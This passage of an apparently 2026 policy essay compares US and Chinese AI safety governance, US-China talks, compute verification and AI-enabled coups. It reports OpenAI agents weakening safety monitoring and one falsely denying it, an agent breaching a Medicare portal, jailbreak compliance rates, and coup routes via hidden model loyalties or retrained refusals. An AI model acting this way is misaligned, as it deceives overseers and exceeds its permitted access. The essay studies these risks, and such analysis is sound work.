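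| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Recommends safeguards for each grade of risk |
| Companies' safety commitments (since December 2024) | Voluntary | Promise safety teams and testing before release |

A Chinese company can therefore lose its service for insulting the nation's heroes, but no specific rule requires it to check whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, acknowledged part of this imbalance in a November 2025 report. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, the report found that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

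CAICT ranked risks by how severe, how likely and how technologically mature they are. It rated loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it thought the risk very severe but unlikely in the near term. This method can fail if a rapid advance makes an unlikely risk likely before anyone revises the ranking. China's leaders have given the subject more attention since then. In July, Xi called for secure and controllable AI in his first appearance at the World AI Conference. In September, the CAC drew attention to loss of control and biological risks, according to the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

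Beijing may also have less formal power to stop a dangerous model than people assume. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has called for a law that would let the State Council suspend AI development or deployment in extreme cases, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. In practice, China's leaders could order a laboratory to stop immediately, even without such a law. But a law would set out who must raise the alarm and on what evidence, which the Wuhan case suggests is the system's weakest point.

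Some Chinese developers have become more cautious though the law doesn't require it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages this summer. Moonshot later did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and also cut its hacking data. A staged release lets a developer try a model with a small or supervised group of users and find problems while it can still withdraw the model. This is probably the most useful precaution available for an open-weight model, provided the developer is willing to cancel the last stage.

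### Which developers test more, and which admit more?

The available tests mostly favour American models, though these tests predate the models now on sale. In CAISI's September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests after testers applied a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAICT, which had no reason to embarrass Chinese companies, also found weak safeguards when it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two high risk and nine medium risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and the models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to trick them.

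The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba were all around a D, as were xAI and Meta, so the largest gap was between three American laboratories and the other companies. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The index gives credit for adopting voluntary policies and publishing information, which puts companies in China at a disadvantage because they rely more on government rules. If a company has published no result for a safety test, it may never have run the test or may have kept the result private.

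Concordia AI runs a risk monitor that tests models from several countries. In the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In its August update, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. If that is right, developers are getting better at making models refuse dangerous requests, but the danger from their models is growing faster than these safeguards reduce it.

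American and Chinese AI companies differ most in what they disclose about their failures. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. On 20 October it described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, an admission that could put off the businesses that buy its agents. No Chinese laboratory seems to have published a comparable list. Chinese agents presumably misbehave too, but outsiders know much less about how, and other developers can't learn from the cases.

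OpenAI's openness had a serious gap, however. In June one of its agents breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was several times as long as the one in Wuhan, though it did far less harm. American states have begun to require companies to report incidents within days, but to the states' own officials, so foreign governments still depend largely on a company's goodwill to be told.

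The Australian case also shows why voluntary disclosure is a weak safeguard. A company that chooses when to report can wait until it has fixed the problem and prepared its explanation. Such a delay after a portal breach is mostly unfair to the people whose data the portal holds, but three months would probably be far too long to wait if an agent had copied itself onto outside computers.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

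In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Altman also scaled back development at OpenAI. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher resigned over safety that month, and another publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10%. This is roughly what Sen's argument would predict, since people inside the companies saw a danger and were free to tell the public.

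The warnings have changed little in government so far. In November Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, but opposed a general pause. Trump has played down the need to slow down, telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Openness can even hinder caution. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

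The most common objection to slowing down is that China wouldn't. Amodei partly accepts this and has warned that Chinese companies could eventually pull ahead. The danger depends on how long the slowdown lasts. With an American lead of about six months, a 90-day wait would use up half the lead if Chinese laboratories kept their pace, and a second would use up the rest.

This probably overstates how much a wait would set the United States back. Amodei's wait would restrict how a company uses a new model in its own research, but wouldn't have to stop the company from selling it. Chinese laboratories also learn from American models by distilling them and copying methods, so their progress would slow somewhat if American models stopped improving. And if the new chip rule works, the American lead may grow. A lead also makes a country safer only if the country can use some of it for safety work.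 Competition with China is a strong objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but a weak one to waits of a few months.

A longer slowdown would need China's agreement. At their September summit, Xi sounded more willing than Trump to accept one, saying that AI should be "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. But China is behind and has an interest in slowing the leader, so Xi's words are weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own laboratories.

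### The US-China talks

The US and China first held formal talks on AI in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* notes that little followed. The talks resumed only this year.

| Meeting in 2026 | What the governments announced on AI |
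|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A dialogue between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans to be involved in major military decisions that use AI |

China's foreign ministry confirmed the May agreement, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The agreement ended what Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls a two-year freeze. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* judges that AI was still a minor subject at the summit. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai point out that the two countries' trade negotiators now handle most of the coordination. It helps that those teams meet often, but they may be tempted to trade safety measures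 for concessions on tariffs or chips.

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. Both governments announced it, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that they haven't made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also use the dialogue to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

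Governments can share over a hotline only what they know. If an American AI agent escaped control, the US government would have to learn of it from the company, and the Medicare case suggests that this could take a while. If a Chinese agent escaped, the news might first have to get past local officials with a reason to hide it, as it did in Wuhan. Rules that make laboratories report quickly to their own governments would therefore contribute as much to the hotline's usefulness as diplomacy has.

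The military promise is vaguer. The evidence for it is mainly Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said it covered "any military decisions", then said it covered major operations. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small raid. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the promise will work. China probably gave up little by making it, since a government white paper had called for human control of weapons a year earlier. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

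McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith and that only pressure through export controls will change its mind. The incident channel is mild evidence against this, but it was an easy commitment to make, so it tells us little about whether Beijing would accept harder ones. A better test would be whether Beijing would admit inspectors if Washington offered a limit on both countries' training runs.

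### Whose promises can the other side check?

Political scientists have long argued that democratic leaders make more credible promises, because voters punish those who break them. The evidence is mixed, and voters may not care much about a technical agreement on AI. There is stronger evidence that democracies find it harder to hide a large violation. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992. An American programme of that size would have been much more likely to leak to the press within 20 years.

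But American promises can be short-lived. Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and he revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. The agreements with Xi are not treaties, so the next president can drop them as easily. Beijing therefore has reason to worry that the United States would openly withdraw from an agreement, just as Washington has reason to worry that China would secretly violate one.

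Inspection can make up for some of this distrust. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American inspectors watch the gates of a Soviet missile factory for years, although the Soviet Union was still a dictatorship when it signed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI, with a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and track chips to check compliance.

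Large training runs are hard to hide. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations in that time would take about 32,000 of them:

10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

With cooling, those chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Satellite images can show a new site of that size and its power lines, but not what the chips are doing, so inspectors would still need to get inside. Missing chips are another problem, because the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for about 20 such runs at once. China would have to account for these chips, which would mean exposing the smugglers and their customers.

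The political systems make this problem lopsided. Chinese officials can learn a good deal about American data centres from company accounts, planning disputes and local newspapers, while American officials know much less about Chinese ones. Inspections would therefore reveal more about China than about the United States, which gives Beijing a reason to refuse them even if it intends to comply. Counting chips would also miss some dangerous work, because better methods reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, and a small team can make progress on those methods with few chips. To detect that work, an agreement would depend on researchers reporting their employers, which is currently much safer in California than in Beijing.

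## Could advanced AI free rulers from needing other people's cooperation?

AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would make rulers much less dependent on other people, though today's systems do only a little of that work. The powerful need help from many people who can withdraw it, including researchers who report their employers. Soldiers can stay in their barracks, officials can deliberately misplace paperwork, workers can strike and taxpayers can hide their income. These refusals matter most in a country like China, where people can't vote the leadership out or sue it, but they have also stopped elected leaders.

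### Whose support a ruler needs

On 3 December 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag the lawmakers out. Most of the soldiers held back, the lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The lawmakers had the law on their side, but it would have helped them little that night if the soldiers had obeyed Yoon.

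*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists, builds a theory on rulers' dependence on other people's support. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. A ruler can reward supporters privately, with money and jobs, or through things that benefit everyone, such as roads and honest courts. A ruler with $1 billion to spend and a coalition of 1,000 can give each supporter $1 million. With a coalition of 10 million, each share is only $100, and most supporters would rather have the roads and courts. Rulers who need many supporters therefore tend to govern better, whatever their character.

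The theory also explains why supporters stay loyal. If a ruler needs 1,000 people out of a selectorate of a million, each supporter knows that a new ruler could easily replace them, so switching sides would probably lose them their place. If the selectorate is only 2,000, a supporter who switches sides has about an even chance of a place under the new ruler.

If AI took over the work of soldiers and officials, the coalition would shrink, and the theory predicts more private rewards and fewer public goods such as roads. The ruler would not necessarily be safer, because fifty engineers and officers who alone can operate the system would be harder to replace than a thousand colonels, and they would know this. The ruler would have to fear them until AI could do their jobs as well.

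### What oil states show

Governments that live on oil revenue can already do without taxpayers. Political scientists call them rentier states, and many have argued that people who pay no taxes have less leverage to demand a say in government. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and found that they did not generally become less democratic when their oil income rose.

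Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. The effect of oil money seems to depend a good deal on who controls the government when it arrives, and the same may be true of AI.

Oil revenue frees a ruler from depending on taxpayers, but not from depending on everyone else. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues in 1978, but that autumn oil workers went on strike and exports collapsed. The following February the army declared itself neutral, and what remained of his government fell the same day. AI, unlike oil, could in principle replace the oil workers and the army too.

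### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments this way without anyone planning it. Each step depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| States and markets serve people partly because they need people's work | Votes and rights are not enough by themselves |
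| AI replaces most of that work | Displaced workers can't move to new tasks, as they did after earlier inventions |
| Firms and states that keep humans in charge lose to those that don't | Competition is fierce, and no law or treaty restrains it |
| States live on AI profits and have less reason to serve citizens | AI profits affect politics as oil money is supposed to |
| Lost influence in one area leads to losses in others | Money keeps buying political influence, and voters don't reverse the trend |
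| The loss becomes permanent | People notice too late, or can no longer protest effectively |

The fourth step makes the obvious remedy for unemployment risky. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggests that governments may have to support people who permanently lose their jobs, perhaps with a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies. This would keep people fed, but as Kulveit and colleagues point out, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer needed them for its revenue.

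The second step hasn't happened yet. Pay for human labour has made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, so a steep fall in that share would be an early sign that the argument is right.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human influence. That combination is open to doubt, because people who lose their jobs in a democracy can still vote, and they would have most of their other leverage early on, while firms and armies still needed many humans. They could use that leverage to slow AI down or to write protections into law. A slow process would give them more chances to do so than a sudden one, provided they recognised what was happening. People in China would have far fewer ways to interrupt the process.

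### AI-enabled coups

Someone could also use AI to seize power quickly and on purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how (Davidson also discusses the paper in a podcast interview, AXRP's *46* (2025)). In one scenario, a head of government replaces staff who might refuse orders with AI that obeys only one person. In another, somebody inside an AI company trains a hidden loyalty into a model, and the army installs the model without knowing about it. In a third, a small group gets the strongest AI before anyone else and uses it to plan the takeover, break into computers and win people over.

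All three versions need AI that matches very capable people at this kind of work. The first two also need armed forces or ministries that have handed real equipment and authority to AI. The third needs a lead large enough that nobody else's AI can detect or counter the plot. None of these conditions clearly holds today, but a government could hand over equipment and authority by itself, through ordinary purchases that each look sensible.

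The paper's remedies address these routes. Developers can train models to refuse to help with a coup, and outside auditors can search them for hidden loyalties. Armies can buy from several suppliers so one corrupted model can't control everything. Giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems also makes it harder for anyone to gain a secret advantage.

The plotters would also be taking a large risk. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, argues that they would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power it had seized. This might deter a sensible dictator, but people who attempt coups are often overconfident.

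### Ten units that have to obey

Suppose a general needs ten units to seize the capital, and a single refusal ruins the plan. Each unit obeys with probability 0.8, and each decides independently. The chance that all ten obey is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%

If AI runs seven of the units and always obeys, only three can refuse:

0.8³ ≈ 0.51, or 51%

The remaining soldiers are no more obedient than before. The general's chances improve almost fivefold because fewer of them have to agree.

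Real units don't decide independently, because officers phone each other, watch the news and try to guess which side will win. Suppose that half the time the country supports the general and each unit obeys with probability 0.98, while the other half of the time it opposes him and each obeys with probability 0.62. The average is still 0.8, but the chance that all ten obey is about 41%, or about 59% with AI running seven of the units. AI therefore adds 18 percentage points, instead of the 40 it adds when units decide independently. At least with these numbers, assuming independence exaggerates how much AI would help.

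The seven AI units are the least independent because, if they run on the same model, they will probably all obey or all refuse. If seven human units decided independently and each had an 80% chance of obeying, all seven would obey only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). The AI units are therefore a better safeguard than the humans they replaced only if the model refuses more than 79% of the time.

A well-trained model might refuse a general's order, but he can try a thousand different wordings on a private copy until one works, or have engineers train the refusal away. If he sounded out colonels that many times, one of them would report him.

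### Two armies and their duty to refuse

China's army belongs to the Communist Party. Political commissars serve alongside commanders, and Party committees within units make the major decisions. This system is designed to prevent the kind of refusal that stopped Yoon, and in 1989 it largely worked. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the leadership removed him and his army went in without him. A military court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

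American officers swear to support the Constitution, and their oath doesn't mention the president. Military law requires them to obey lawful orders and does not excuse those who carry out plainly illegal ones. Refusing is risky, though, because military law presumes that orders are lawful, and an officer who refuses one and turns out to be wrong faces a court-martial. When six Democratic members of Congress reminded troops in November 2025 that they can refuse illegal orders, President Trump called their message seditious.

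Armed forces currently use AI mostly to find targets, plan and coordinate. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that a US Army corps using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had about 20 people doing work that took about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) says China's army is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to help with hacking. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so this account needs support from a source with less at stake.

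These uses reduce the number of people who choose targets and who might object to one. They don't yet replace the soldiers needed to hold a parliament building. Even the drones in Ukraine are not fully autonomous, as Amodei notes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI.

An obedient drone army would remove the risk of a commander refusing orders, as General Xu Qinxian did in 1989 when he was told to lead troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. But someone would have to operate the drones, and Xi Jinping, who has purged most of his senior generals, would have good reason to worry about who controlled them. The Party might split control among several bodies to guard against a coup by one commander, but this would not protect the public from the Party.

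For the United States, Amodei proposes a substitute for the officer's oath. Courts or a legal review panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and developers could train the weapons' software to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders. He would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country. An off switch works only if the judge hears about the order in time. A ban is easier to enforce, since anyone who saw such a weapon on an American street would know it was illegal.

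### Four ways to hold powerful AI

Who could misuse AI of this strength depends on who holds the models and who can give orders to the holders.

| Arrangement | Who could seize control | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| The state owns the models | The head of government, or the head of the agency that runs them | Staff with access, rival agencies, and courts if they are independent |
| Private companies hold them under state command (closest to China) | The top leadership, or a security chief acting in its name | Rivals within the leadership; company engineers, at great personal risk |
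| A few private companies hold them under law (closest to the US) | A chief executive or a few insiders, or a president working with one company | Courts, Congress, employees and competing companies |
| Anyone can download them | Whoever has the most chips and weapons | Others with copies and enough chips; nobody can withdraw the model |

State ownership lets a leader use AI with the cooperation of the fewest people. A government with its own frontier model would not need permission from a company like Anthropic, so the refusal that began the Pentagon dispute could not happen. Independent courts would still help, but information about the misuse would have to reach them from inside a secret programme.

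Chinese AI companies are only a weak check on the leadership's use of their models. A founder can delay or negotiate over ordinary business, but would be very unlikely to refuse an order that the leadership thought its survival depended on.

The American arrangement includes the most independent people, and competitors with similar AI could help expose a plot. These safeguards would weaken if one company's models became far better than its competitors', or if AI did most of a laboratory's work. In the second case, staff would have less power over the company. Employees' threat to resign brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI, but a similar threat would then do little to stop a chief executive's plot.

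Releasing models openly prevents any one group from having exclusive access to them. But a government with 100,000 chips can run vastly more copies than a city's newspapers and lawyers can. A general could also train his copy to stop refusing to help with a coup, so open release removes that safeguard.

The American arrangement looks like the safest of the four for now, as long as several companies stay close in AI capability and the courts stay independent, neither of which is guaranteed.

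### The case for a democratic lead

Amodei and Anthropic conclude from the same dangers that democracies must stay ahead in AI. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, which limits their power, and Amodei thinks AI would remove that limit. He also expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so the leading country's advantage could keep growing. He has compared a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If a dictatorship developed such AI first, its own people might never be able to overthrow it, and other countries might not be able to resist it. Anthropic therefore wants the US government to tighten chip controls and secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

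Much depends on whether a lead in AI grows by itself. The current lead of about six months is far from overwhelming military superiority. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that called for a slowdown, gives as its main reason for alarm that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If that continues, six months could become a decisive advantage, unless Chinese laboratories keep copying American methods about as fast as Americans invent them.

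Critics doubt that having better AI models would give a country such power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model turns into military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. A government that expected to become defenceless would have a strong reason to act before that happened. Amodei gives Beijing more reason to do so by suggesting publicly that powerful AI might defeat nuclear deterrence.

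The case also rests on democracies using AI differently. Clark (2025) told Congress that AI from authoritarian countries would be "inescapably" bound up with authoritarianism, whatever its builders personally wanted. Chinese models often refuse political requests, which partly supports this claim, but "inescapably" is too strong. Perplexity trained such refusals out of a DeepSeek model within weeks of its release, and any government can use a drone to follow a crowd.

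### Would a lead protect democracy at home?

Amodei thinks democracies could misuse AI too. He lists the Chinese Communist Party as the first threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He includes democracies because AI tools may need so few people to run them that leaders could get around the usual safeguards. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

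The foreign half of this programme is moving faster than the domestic half. Washington tightened its chip controls again in November, while most of the limits at home are still proposals, such as Amodei's call to stop agencies buying Americans' data from brokers. If the United States won a lead under these conditions, it would go to whoever was president, and Congress now restrains presidents much less than it did in 2023.

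It would also go to a company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against trusting Amodei with so much power and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it warns about. Amodei's argument isn't wrong just because he profits from it, and he has asked for regulation that would bind his own company. But the policy he recommends would make Anthropic more powerful even if its safeguards for the public never became law.

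Supporters reply that a close race is worse for safety than a comfortable lead. Anthropic argues that closely matched companies release models with less testing, and that governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, but extending the lead from six months to 24 would require a period of intense competition, with the same pressures. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude while the United States was ahead, so a lead doesn't by itself make a government willing to accept limits.

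Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* raises a separate problem with Amodei's proposed coalition. An engineered disease or an AI that escapes control would threaten countries inside and outside the coalition, so rules made only by its members would not cover some of the places where a disaster could start. Amodei hopes other countries will join later, once they meet the coalition's standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also supports coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls.

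It would be dangerous if the Chinese leadership alone had the strongest AI, first of all for people in China, who have the fewest ways to resist. That is a good reason for the United States not to fall behind, but a much weaker reason to seek the largest possible lead, especially before the law limits what an American president or chief executive could do with it.

### How Chinese officials and scholars see it

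Chinese officials reject the idea that AI is safe only in certain countries' hands. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their social system, and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development of it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese government also disputes the label "authoritarian". Its white paper of December 2021 describes China as a distinct kind of democracy, in which consultation matters more than competition between parties.

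Chinese scholars tend to stress openness and human control. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that open models are safer because outsiders can find their faults. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that humans must keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in 2024 and found that many Chinese defence experts questioned whether AI was reliable enough for war.

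China's official position is as self-interested as Anthropic's, because a country that is behind in AI gains from open models and loses from export controls. China's complaint is still reasonable from the point of view of Brazil or Indonesia, which would have no vote in Washington or Beijing. But equal rights between states don't give citizens a way to stop their own government from misusing AI, and human control of AI does little to protect them if their leaders are the ones in control.

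Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, reports the views of Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher whose blog post went viral in September. Liu expects AI to lead either to shared abundance or to a world where a few technology companies hold most of the resources and everyone else has only weak AI. He wants the best models to be open and cheap, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide them. He keeps working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, and American labs give a similar reason for racing China. He cut short his description of the better future, which he called communism, because he worried that it wouldn't get past the censors.
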